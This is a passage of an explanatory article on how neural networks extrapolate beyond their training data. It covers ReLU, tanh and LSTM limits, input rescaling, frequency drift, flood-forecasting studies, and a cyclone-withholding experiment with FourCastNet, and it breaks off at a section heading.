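| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 3 | 33 |

All three are too low because the true curve keeps getting steeper beyond the data. If it flattened out there, the straight line would be too high.

The error also starts out small. A tenth of a unit past the edge, the straight line is off by 0.01. For any smooth curve, the error from continuing the tangent a distance $d$ past the edge is at most $d^2/2$ times the curve's largest second derivative, in absolute value, over that distance. The error therefore depends on how far the case lies beyond the training range and how much the true curve bends there, and crossing the boundary is harmless in itself.

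The tangent at the border is the best case for a straight continuation. A ReLU network's last piece has some width, and if it meets the curve at $3 - h$ and at 3, its slope is only $6 - h$. With $h = 0.5$, the error at $x = 6$ is 10.5, compared with 9 for the tangent.

Rocha and colleagues ran the same test with other units. Their sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the 9 at the edge of the data. The error grows without bound because the output stays flat while the true value keeps rising. Rocha and colleagues describe the error as bounded, and so call this a gentler failure than the ReLU's, but far from the data it is larger than the error of a straight line. At $x = 10$, where the true value is 100, a plateau at 23 misses by 77 and the tangent by 49.

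A network whose output flattens outside its training range can still predict well there if the true function also levels off. Dakhmouche and Gorji tested a standard sigmoid network outside its training range and found a mean squared error of 1.17 for a sine wave but only 0.0018 for a tanh curve.

Rocha and colleagues also tested the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is standard in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A single GELU is flat on one side and rises on the other, but a network fitted to $x^2$ combines units that face both ways, so it can slope on both sides. Theirs had 34 units facing one way and 30 facing the other. Its slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the true slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges of the training data. At $x = 200$ it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 continued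 as sloping lines on both sides.

### A straight line or a drift towards the average

The output of a finite ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line in any direction, because the network has a limited number of breakpoints. This argument doesn't show how soon that happens, and it doesn't cover a theoretical, infinitely wide network, which never runs out of breakpoints. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu et al., 2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent also approach a straight line along every direction from the origin, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$. The proof applies to very wide networks whose parameters barely move during training. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted to the outputs beyond the training range explained more than 99% of the variation, so the outputs became almost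 straight soon after leaving the data.

Continuing in a straight line is correct if the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues also proved that these networks learn a linear target everywhere, given enough training data that covers every direction. Coverage matters because the network can have a different slope in each direction. Data from days that are both hotter and wetter than average determines the slope in that direction, but leaves the slope towards hot and dry days largely undetermined.

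A ReLU network can also extrapolate some targets that aren't a single straight line. Rocha and colleagues report that a network trained on both sides of the corner in $|x|$ continues the function with essentially no error, but that every corner has to be in the training range. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

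Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs of image and text models often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. That constant is close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a network trained with squared error, it is the average of the training outcomes. For a network that predicts a normal distribution, it is a wide distribution with the mean and spread of all the training outcomes. A weather model that behaved this way would forecast the long-term average.

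Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three training losses, using both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small separate model to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant. The networks that predicted normal distributions predicted wider ones as the inputs became less familiar, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

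Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which training adapts to patterns that are common in the data. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those patterns, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. By the last layers, the constants that the network adds at each step largely determine the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the constants alone produced a prediction close to the best one that ignores the input. They confirmed this mechanism on handwritten digits and small photographs, but their theory covers only a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

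Xu and colleagues' result applies most clearly when a network has few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation layers, which would keep the signal inside the network from growing by rescaling it. Rocha and colleagues limit their claims about growing errors to networks of this kind. Kang and colleagues' result applies to inputs made up of very many numbers, such as images, that differ in kind from the training data.

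The kind of unfamiliarity probably matters as much as the kind of network. If a ReLU network has no added constants, doubling the input exactly doubles the output, however many layers there are. A stronger version of a familiar pattern therefore produces a stronger response, whereas an unfamiliar pattern of ordinary strength can produce a weak one. Kang and colleagues mostly tested unfamiliar patterns, using rotated digits, added noise, and sketches in place of photographs. A record heatwave could be a stronger version of a familiar heatwave, an unfamiliar arrangement of winds, or both.

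Their tests also assume that the correct answers for unfamiliar inputs are distributed much like those in training. For example, a rotated 6 is still one of ten digits. But for a record temperature, the correct answer lies beyond all the earlier ones, so drifting towards the average is nearly the worst way for a forecast to err, as the last columns of the table for $x^2$ show.

Neither result is enough to predict how an AI weather model will behave, because such a model has millions of inputs. The drift would also depend on what the network outputs. If it outputs the change over the next six hours, the constant is the average change, which is close to zero, so the forecast drifts towards "no change" instead of towards the average weather. Either way, the forecast would look plausible. Rocha and colleagues consider this the more dangerous failure, because a forecaster is more likely to notice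 an implausibly extreme value than one that is too mild.

### Why a low training error doesn't settle the continuation

The rules $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ agree exactly at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, and at $x = 1.5$ they give 2.25 and 2. Someone with slightly noisy data between 1 and 2 could fit either rule well and would have no obvious reason to prefer one over the other. But at $x = 4$ the rules give 16 and 64, and at $x = 10$ they give 100 and 262,144.

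Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that, for any limited range of training data, infinitely many processes agree on that range to within any chosen tolerance but differ by any amount outside it. Two networks can therefore have the same training error and the same error on held-out cases from that range, yet give completely different forecasts beyond it.

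They also put a number on how hard it is to choose. Suppose the data comes from one of two known processes whose typical (root mean square) gap within the training range is $\varepsilon$, and that each of $n$ observations has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Whatever test someone uses to pick the true process, its success rate in the less favourable of the two cases is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

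where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 0.01, noise of 1 and 1,000 observations, the limit is 56%, barely better than tossing a coin. With 100,000 observations it is 94%, which hardly limits anything. So the formula is a real obstacle only while noise swamps the difference between the processes. With enough clean data, a small difference inside the range can in principle give away the right continuation.

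Networks fail to extrapolate even when the data could distinguish between the candidate rules. In the experiment with $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$, the typical gap between them was about 0.19 and the noise was 0.2, so a hundred observations would be plenty for a test choosing only between those two rules. A network trained on data from $x^2$ had an error of 1.2% within the training range and 85% for $x$ between 2 and 10. With data from $4^{x-1}$, the errors were 1.4% and 100%. These percentages are normalized deviations, so a forecast of zero everywhere would score 100%. A constant forecast of 6 would score about 85% on $x^2$, and the largest true value in training was 4. Outside the training range, the network's own structure determined its forecasts, not a choice between the two rules.

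The same happened with a sine wave. Between −π and π, the polynomial

$$x - \frac{x^3}{6} + \frac{x^5}{120} - \frac{x^7}{5040} + \frac{x^9}{362880}$$

differs from $\sin x$ by at most 0.007. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12, and at 3π the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on noise-free values of the sine between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% there and 156% between π and 3π, worse than forecasting zero. The same network had an error of 0.3% in both places when they changed its input features from $x$ to $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, so its training error gave no hint of the difference.

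Prior training can also supply the missing assumption, whether or not it is right. TimesFM is a forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of the sine, it continued the wave with an error of 8.9%. They then gave it values of the polynomial, and it again predicted a wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had produced the data.

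Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test, is of limited help. In 300 trials with a sine wave, Aguilar and colleagues used it to choose among four sets of input features. It selected the sine and cosine 81% of the time and a polynomial in the other 56 trials. A test on a narrow strip just outside the training range selected the sine and cosine every time, because the candidates had begun to separate there. Suppose two processes have a typical gap of $\varepsilon$ inside the range and separate at a rate of at least $r$ beyond it. In a strip of width $\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon/r$, their typical gap is then at least as large as it is inside the range. This test needs data from the strip, and someone still has to decide how far beyond it to trust the selected features.

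A physics-based model uses its equations to predict conditions outside the range of past data. The equations can be wrong in places too, particularly where they approximate processes smaller than a grid cell, but the range of past data doesn't determine what they predict outside it.

### How far stable extrapolation reaches

The argument from indistinguishable processes allows the true function to do anything beyond the data. Real processes are usually more orderly. If the true function belongs to a restricted class, two candidates that agree closely on the training range may be unable to diverge quickly outside it. Adcock and colleagues, whose experiments with widening boxes showed errors that kept decreasing outside the training data, work out how restricted the class must be for this to hold.

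They require the function to be holomorphic, meaning that it extends smoothly from real inputs to complex ones. With one variable and training data between −1 and 1, the function must extend to an ellipse in the complex plane that surrounds this interval and has its foci at −1 and 1. Let $\rho$ be the sum of the ellipse's two semi-axes. As Adcock and colleagues explain, building on earlier work, polynomials fitted to the data can then extrapolate as far as $\omega$ if

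$$\omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1} < \rho.$$

Equivalently, $\omega$ must lie inside the ellipse. The function must also be bounded there, because the problem has no stable solution without some such limit.

The reach can be surprisingly short, and it shrinks as the true function's features get sharper. The function $1/(1 + x^2)$ is a smooth bell on the real line, but it divides by zero at the imaginary number $x = i$. The largest ellipse that avoids this point crosses the real line at 1.41. A bell five times narrower, $1/(1 + 25x^2)$, has a reach of only 1.02, or 2% beyond the data.

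Within that reach, the error of noise-free polynomial fits falls exponentially as their degree $n$ rises. Noise makes this hard to exploit, because errors inside the training range can grow by a factor of up to $n(\omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1})^n$ at a distance $\omega$. For $\omega = 2$, the number in brackets is 3.73. The polynomial fits at the start of this section showed this growth: each step from a line to a quadratic to a cubic multiplied the typical error at $x = 2$ by about 3.6. Limiting this growth requires a lower degree than the noise-free theory would suggest, and the error then falls much more slowly as data is added.

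Extrapolation slows learning less when a function has many variables, because learning such a function is slow even inside the training box. Adcock and colleagues prove that the error outside the box can fall at the same rate as the error inside, apart from a constant factor, and they call this a blessing of high dimensionality. The result requires most of the variables to have little effect. Each variable $i$ has a number $b_i$ that is larger when the function is less smooth in that variable, and these numbers must shrink quickly enough along the list of variables. An overall parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how far the function extends to complex-valued inputs.

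Suppose the error inside the box falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$ with $m$ training cases, and every side of the box grows by the same factor. The largest growth that keeps this rate then depends on the ratio of $\varepsilon$ to the sum of the $b_i$:

| Ratio of $\varepsilon$ to the sum of the $b_i$ | Sides can grow by up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 144% |

The sides can grow more if the error is allowed to fall more slowly as data are added. At a ratio of 1, they can grow by 17% instead of 3% if the error only has to fall like $m^{-0.11}$, but halving the error then takes about 500 times as much data. The sides can also grow by different amounts, so variables that hardly affect the outcome can go far outside their training range, while influential ones have to stay close to it.

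Errors in the training data limit the accuracy that can be guaranteed. If every training value may be off by up to 0.001, the guaranteed accuracy in the $1/m$ case is only around 0.01, times a constant that depends on the function and the size of the larger box.

The proofs don't show that an ordinary training run will reach this accuracy. They use specially built tanh networks, whose hidden layers can take only certain preset weights and which imitate polynomials over a box chosen in advance. They also assume that training finds the best network of this kind, which nobody can guarantee in practice. The theorem is consistent with the levelling-off of tanh networks, because that can happen outside the box.

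Extrapolation can work even when the function isn't smooth. The function $|x|$ has a corner at zero and isn't holomorphic in any ellipse around the training interval, so the polynomial theory doesn't support extrapolating it any distance beyond that interval, yet a ReLU network continues it almost perfectly. For $x^2$, a quadratic fitted to noise-free data continues the function exactly, while the ReLU network's error keeps growing. How far a forecast can be trusted beyond the data depends on how well the model's form matches the true function, and nobody has shown that either kind of match holds for the atmosphere.

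Adcock and colleagues also leave out extrapolation in time. Their theorems cover a learned function applied once to an input outside the box, but a forecaster in a rollout applies its function repeatedly to its own predictions, including the errors in them.

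## What happens when a time series leaves its past range?

Forecasting models reach the edge of their training data more often than most other predictive models, because they train on the past and predict the future. Someone building an image classifier can shuffle the photographs before setting some aside for testing, so that the test photographs resemble the training ones, but the future values of a time series aren't available to mix into the training data.

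The 0.2% chance of a new high or low after 1,000 training cases assumed that the cases were independent. Suppose instead that the series moves up or down by a random step each day, roughly as a share price does. After 1,000 days, the chance that the next value is a new high or low is about

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi \times 1000}} \approx 3.6\%,$$

and the value a hundred days ahead has roughly a one in five chance of lying outside the past range. A steady trend makes this certain in the end. If a city keeps growing, its quietest day will eventually use more electricity than the busiest day in the training data. A level shift can have the same effect overnight, for example when a large factory connects to the grid.

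### What rescaling each window fixes

Many forecasting networks deal with part of this problem by rescaling their input. The program takes the window of recent values, subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then runs the network on the result and reverses both steps on the output. Suppose the training series repeats 10, 12, 14, 12, and the network uses four values to predict the fifth.

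| Window | Rescaled window | True next value | Is the rescaled window familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14, 12 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 110, 112, 114, 112 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 | 110 | Yes |
| 20, 24, 28, 24 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 10 | No |
| 10, 12, 14, 112 | −0.62, −0.58, −0.53, 1.73 | 110 | No |

The second window is far outside the training range, but rescaling makes it identical to a training window. The network outputs −1.41, the program multiplies this by 1.41 and adds 112, and the forecast is 110, which is correct. A network without rescaling would have to extrapolate from 14 to beyond 100, either in a straight line or by levelling off, depending on the type of units in the network.

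In the fourth window, every value is within the training range, but the series now repeats every two steps instead of every four. Rescaling does not help because the dynamics have changed, not the level.

The level shift happens within the last window. The jump to 112 accounts for most of the standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the differences within the old cycle to about 0.05. It is also unclear whether the 112 is the start of a new level, in which case the next value is 110, or came from a faulty sensor, in which case the next value is 10. More values will resolve this ambiguity, but the old cycle stays compressed until the shift has passed out of the window.

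Rescaling also helps with straight trends. The windows [10, 12, 14, 16] and [100, 150, 200, 250] both become [−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34], and the correct next value for both is 2.24, so a network trained on one rising line can continue any other. A series that doubles at every step has a different shape. The window [10, 20, 40, 80] becomes [−1.03, −0.65, 0.09, 1.59], and the correct next value is 4.57, about twice as far from the mean as any value in the straight-line case.

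Rescaling removes the level of the series from the network's input. This is harmless if the series behaves the same way at every level. But if the series measures the depth of water in a tank that overflows at 111, the sequence 110, 112, 114, 112 cannot occur, and a window just below 111 needs a different forecast from a window of the same shape near the bottom.

### When a rollout leaves the data by itself

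A forecast can leave a series' past range even when the series itself stays within it. In a rollout, where the network takes its own forecasts as inputs, small errors can compound until an input is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the true value stays at 10, the training maximum is 14, and the network outputs 2% more than its input. The error after one step is 0.2, but after 17 steps the forecast passes 14, since $10 \times 1.02^{17} \approx 14.002$. From then on, training no longer constrains how the network responds to its own forecasts.

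Fang and Mengaldo (2025), in *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, compared four kinds of network on the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. They measured forecast length in Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. All four networks had similar errors for a single step, but in rollouts from 5,000 starting states, a graph neural network broke down after about one Lyapunov time, while a transformer, a convolutional network and an LSTM stayed stable for ten.

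Fang and Mengaldo also estimated each state's local dimension, which is the number of directions in which the system can move nearby. It was often too high in rollouts of two simulated systems, one of them a fluid flow. They suggest that forecasts with large errors drift away from the historical states, possibly towards the borders of the region where the system normally moves, but they did not test this explanation separately.

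In their study's weather forecasts, by contrast, sea-level pressure settled over 40 steps into a narrower set of states, with a lower local dimension than in the real atmosphere. A check for values outside the training range would miss this kind of drift, because every pressure on the map can be within that range even when the map as a whole is too simple.

### A small frequency error over a long window

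A forecaster can make large errors on a cycle that is only slightly slower than any in its training data. Suppose the slowest wave in the training data has a period of 24 hours, and a network predicts that wave for a series with a period of 25 hours. The two waves start together, but their frequencies differ by 1/24 − 1/25, or 1/600 of a cycle per hour. After 300 hours they are half a cycle apart, so one peaks when the other bottoms out.

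For two sine waves whose frequencies differ by $d$, the average squared error over a window of length $W$, divided by the variance of the wave, is approximately

$$2\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi W d)}{2\pi W d}\right).$$

The product $Wd$ is the drift in cycles by the end of the window. On this scale, a flat forecast at the wave's average scores 1.

| Window | Drift by the end, in cycles | Relative squared error |
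|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5 days | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 12.5 days | 0.5 | 2 |
| 25 days | 1 | 2 |

The forecast's frequency is off by 4% throughout. It looks excellent over one day, but over 12.5 days its error is twice that of a flat line.

Zheng and Layton (2026), in *Why Directly Learning Periodic Trajectories Can Fail*, turn this into a theorem. Their networks don't predict the future of a series from its past. They take the parameters of a system, such as reaction rates, and output the cycle that the system settles into, recorded over a fixed window. Let the system's frequency lie a distance $d$ outside the training frequencies, let $e^2$ be the network's average squared error over the window, and let $V$ be the variance of the true cycle. Then

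$$\frac{e^2}{V} \ge \min\{(Wd)^2,\, 1\} - o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a remainder that vanishes as the window grows.

The proof compares a system at the border of the training frequencies with one just outside. The network's output changes only gradually with the system's parameters, so it predicts nearly the same trajectory for both. But the true trajectories drift apart and can differ by a full cycle by the end of a long window, so the network can't be accurate for both systems. The bound is weaker than the sine example because it also covers networks that reduce their worst error by predicting a flatter trajectory.

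The theorem applies only close to the border, and only if the network is accurate at the border itself and its sensitivity to the parameters grows more slowly than the window. A network whose sensitivity grew in step with the window could have errors below the bound. The theorem also applies only in the limit of very long windows. In the experiments, the average error at each amount of drift was above the bound for every window length, but the smallest errors stayed above it only for long windows, starting at 302 hours for a system with an average period of about 5 hours.

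The practical evidence comes from much shorter windows. Zheng and Layton used a model of the daily clock in fruit flies and the Goodwin oscillator, a simple model of a biochemical feedback loop. They trained on systems with short periods, tested on systems with longer ones, and made the window only as long as the longest period in the training data. They standardised the variables, so a constant forecast would have a mean squared error of about 1.

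| | Goodwin oscillator | Fruit fly clock |
|---|---|---|
| Periods within the training range, fixed window | 0.00005 | 0.0008 |
| Longer periods, fixed window | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Longer periods, time rescaled to one cycle | 0.010 | 0.016 |

In the last row, the network learns the shape of one cycle with time stretched to a standard length, and a separate network learns the period. This standardizes time in the same way that window rescaling standardizes level, and it removes more than 90% of the error in the shape.

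Predicting values at actual times still requires putting the period back in. The second network typically misestimated the longer periods by about 4%. This hardly mattered over one cycle, where the errors were 0.036 and 0.038, but over five cycles they rose to 0.60 and 0.48. Two sine waves with that much drift would have relative errors of about 0.56 and 0.39, so drift alone could account for most of the loss of accuracy.

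The same mechanism can ruin forecasts well inside the training range. When Zheng and Layton let every Goodwin system run for a long fixed time before recording, systems with almost identical parameters ended up at unrelated points in their cycles. The training error stayed below 0.0011, but the error on new systems from the same range was about 1. In runs with long enough delays, the networks did best in the first four passes through the data, when they predicted little more than the average of the cycle. With further training they predicted distinct waves, mostly out of phase, and the error rose to between 1.69 and 1.82 times that of predicting the average, close to the factor of 2 in the sine example.

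A forecaster that receives the recent past has an advantage over these networks because it can infer the phase and period from its input. But a 1% error in frequency still puts its forecast half a cycle out of phase after 50 cycles, whether the error comes from noise or from the network reverting to frequencies in its training data.

### Models pretrained on other series

Users apply pretrained forecasters such as TimesFM to a new series without further training. The new series can then leave its own past range without leaving the training data. For example, a town's electricity demand may be at a record level while the training data contains hundreds of series with the same shape.

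This helped TimesFM continue the sine wave. Aguilar and colleagues also tested whether extra inputs would help, and ran the same tests on TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data. They changed only the form of the inputs and outcomes, not either model's parameters. The table gives the normalized deviations outside the observed window (a forecast of zero scores 100%), with an ordinary straight-line fit to the same transformed data for comparison.

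| | Sine, time only | Sine, with $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs | $x^2$, with logarithms of $x$ and the outcome | $4^{x-1}$, with the logarithm of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% | 28.3% | 29.6% |
| TabPFN | 226% | 0.1% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Straight-line fit | – | 0.0% | 3.2% | 12.8% |

TabPFN's sine wave forecast went from much worse than useless to nearly perfect because $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ repeat. The later inputs fall on the same circle as the earlier ones, so the model only has to fill in between known points. Logarithms turn $x^2$ into a straight line, but the forecast still has to go beyond the training data, because the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 and the inputs from 2 to 10 become 0.69 to 2.30. Aguilar and colleagues report that TabPFN kept its output near the training values. TimesFM did better but was clearly less accurate than the straight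 line.

In every successful case, a researcher who already knew the formula behind the series chose the right inputs. The series were also smooth curves with little or no noise. The results are some evidence about cycles and growth, but they don't show what a pretrained model does when a real series jumps to a new level or changes its dynamics halfway through.

### The ceiling on an LSTM's flood forecasts

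Flood forecasting has the best evidence on real series, because hydrologists have pushed one kind of network past its data in two different ways. The network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a year of daily weather one day at a time and predicts the flow of a river. Each of its units keeps a memory value $c_t$, updated on day $t$ by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

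The three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the unit forgets, takes in and passes on. The new information $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1. All four depend on the day's weather and the previous day's $h$ values.

The final layer adds up the $h$ values of all $K$ units with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$. Since $o_t$ is below 1 and the tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $h$ value also lies between −1 and 1, and so

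$$y = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k h_k \;<\; b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_k|.$$

Once training has fixed the weights of the three units at 2, −1 and 0.5 and the constant at 0.3, the forecast stays below 3.8 no matter how much rain falls.

Kratzert (2024) derived the ceiling in *HESS Opinions*. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters. They trained five LSTMs with 64 units each on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments (areas that drain into a river). They expressed flow in millimetres per day over the catchment, so it can be compared directly with rainfall. The average ceiling was 73 mm a day, while the highest flow in the training data was 183 mm a day, from a flood on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005.

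The networks could not reproduce a flood they had trained on twenty times. The weights could grow during training, but fitting the highest flows better would have improved the training score very little, because only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above 73 mm. Baste and colleagues suspect it might also have reduced accuracy on ordinary days.

They then tested the networks on synthetic storms. On 201 days of very heavy rain in 25 catchments, they replaced the actual rainfall with official estimates of the rainfall expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years, over one, three or five days. For comparison, they ran a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional model that tracks water through a series of stores.

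The LSTMs' highest predicted flow was 60 mm, on a day with 304 mm of rain. Raising the rain to 1,000 mm a day for several days did not raise their predictions above 60 mm. In the three catchments with the strongest response, one-day rainfall rose by 39% from the 50-year to the 300-year storm, while the LSTM forecasts rose by 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. Hydrologists expect the share of rain that runs off to rise in bigger storms, or at least not to fall, because the ground becomes saturated. The hybrid's highest forecast, 144 mm, was also below the 183 mm reached in the training data.

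The forecasts stopped at 60 mm, which the ceiling of 73 mm doesn't explain. Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated when the absolute value of its tanh exceeded 0.9. During one-day storms, between about 40% and 75% of the units were saturated, and that share hardly changed as rainfall increased, even at 1,000 mm in a day. More units saturated in three-day storms. Baste and colleagues conclude that the gates keep much of a sudden downpour out of the memory.

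One day of rain, however heavy, adds less than 1 to a unit's memory, because the product $i_t g_t$ in the update formula is always smaller than 1. If the memory starts at zero, its tanh is below 0.76 after one day and can reach 0.995 after three.

Larger networks and more data raised the upper limit on the forecasts, but the actual forecasts rose by less. The flows in this table are in millimetres per day.

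| Units | Training catchments | Highest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Giving the largest errors extra weight during training raised the ceiling of the 64-unit networks from 73 to 110 mm, but the forecast for the strongest storm rose only from 60 to 63 mm.

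Nobody has measured a river's flow during these storms, so the true flows are unknown. The study also changed the rain but left the temperature and sunshine as they were, which may have produced odd combinations of weather. The study is strong evidence that the forecasts respond implausibly to extreme rain, but it cannot show how large the errors would be.

### Floods withheld from training

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested LSTMs on real floods and came to a much more favourable conclusion. For each of 498 US catchments, they estimated how rare each year's highest flow was. They trained the LSTMs only on years whose peak was no rarer than a once-in-five-years flood, and tested them on years with larger peaks.

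They compared a standard LSTM with three other models. The first was an LSTM modified so that water can't appear or vanish inside it. The second was the Sacramento model, a conventional model built from a few water stores, and they recalibrated it on the same years. The third was the US National Water Model, which simulates the physical processes in detail. They had to use it as it was, and its calibration period included large floods. They used two scores, both reported as medians over the catchments. High-flow bias is the error on the top 2% of flows. Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting the average.

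| | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento | National Water Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE, ordinary split by date | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| NSE, large floods withheld | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| High-flow bias, ordinary split | −7% | −13% | −16% | −13% |
| High-flow bias, large floods withheld | −17% | −24% | −31% | −20% |

The LSTM had the best NSE and the smallest high-flow bias on the withheld floods. When Frame and colleagues grouped the yearly peaks by rarity, it also had the lowest average error in every group except floods with return periods of 25 to 50 years and 50 to 100 years, where the National Water Model's error was slightly lower. They conclude that the common worry that data-driven models are unreliable in extreme events is mistaken.

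NSE can rise in flood years without better forecasts, because flow varies more in those years and this makes the denominator larger. The bias is more informative, although Frame and colleagues warn that it is a volatile measure. All four models forecast the highest flows too low, and the LSTM's bias more than doubled. The bias of the National Water Model, which nobody had retrained, also grew by about 7 percentage points, so part of the increase comes from the harder test years. The LSTM's bias grew by 10 points and the Sacramento model's by 16.

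The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Frame and colleagues tested whether an LSTM predicts large floods better than other models do, while Baste and colleagues tested whether its forecasts make sense as rainfall keeps increasing. The best available model can still produce forecasts that are much too low. Baste and colleagues also found the LSTM slightly more accurate than the hybrid when they used the actual rather than substituted rainfall for their 201 days, with an RMSE of 1.08 mm a day compared with 1.22.

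The floods also differ in size. About 78% of the withheld flood years had peaks expected once in 5 to 25 years, while the smallest synthetic storms were those expected once in 50 years. The cut-off for withholding was also set separately for each catchment, but a single network was trained on all 498. Its training data may therefore have included ordinary flows in wet catchments as large as the floods withheld from dry ones, so most of the withheld floods were probably well below the network's ceiling. Results from the mass-conserving LSTM support this. Its output is the water that leaves its stores, so more rain can always produce more flow, yet it underestimated the withheld floods more than the standard LSTM did. If the ceiling had been the main problem, it should have underestimated them less.

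Later work with similar tests has been less favourable to the plain LSTM. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, 2025) found that hybrids and LSTMs performed about equally in most cases, but hybrids had slightly lower errors on the most extreme floods and produced higher peaks. By contrast, *Investigating the Upper Limit of ML-Based Stochastic Discharge Simulations* (Jankowfsky, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) states that LSTMs extrapolate well to synthetic rainfall if they train on enough river gauges. This is a short conference abstract from the risk company Moody's, so it is weak evidence against the measured limits, although larger training sets also raised the highest forecasts in the Swiss experiments.

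Baste and colleagues object that withholding floods is unrealistic, since no forecaster would discard the most valuable years in the record. The objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how well a working system will do. But of the two designs, only withholding allows a comparison with what a river actually did. Its weakness here is that it removed large floods catchment by catchment, so comparable flows from other rivers stayed in the training data.

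## What happens when the strongest storms are taken out of the training data?

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter removal experiment than the flood study, using tropical cyclones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they removed the strongest storms worldwide from the training data, trained an AI weather model on the rest, and tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest class. They call such events gray swans, meaning events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain none.

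Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, describe a small precedent for this design, a 2019 experiment on the Lorenz system. A network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very poorly on any part that the researchers had removed from the training data. A weather network has a better chance, because its training data still contain plenty of other violent weather after the strongest cyclones are removed.

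### Five training sets

The team used FourCastNet, an AI weather model from the chip maker NVIDIA that forecasts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps. It was the first leading model of its kind that outside researchers could train, and it takes much less computing to train than GraphCast. But each training run still took about seven days on four high-end graphics processors, and the experiment needed 25 runs.

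Stronger cyclones have lower sea-level pressure at their centres. The average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). Within ERA5, Sun and colleagues counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, and they used 988 hPa as a rough boundary between Categories 2 and 3. More storms count as Category 5 under the official scale, which is based on wind speed.

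Each training case is a state of the whole globe, so removing a cyclone also removes that day's weather everywhere else. Taking out the strongest storms therefore removed a quarter of all the states from 1979 to 2015. Four other training sets served as comparisons.

| Training set | What the team removed | Share of states removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | 0% |
| No strong cyclones | States with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | 25% |
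| Random cut | Other states, chosen at random and matched by season | 25% |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | States with such a pressure in the western Pacific | roughly 13% |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | States with such a pressure in the North Atlantic | roughly 2% |

The team trained five networks on each set, starting from different random parameters, and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm and 5,100 across all storms for each training set. They made these forecasts twice, once starting one day before the storm's pressure reached 988 hPa (the weak phase) and once starting one day after (the strong phase).

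### What the networks forecast

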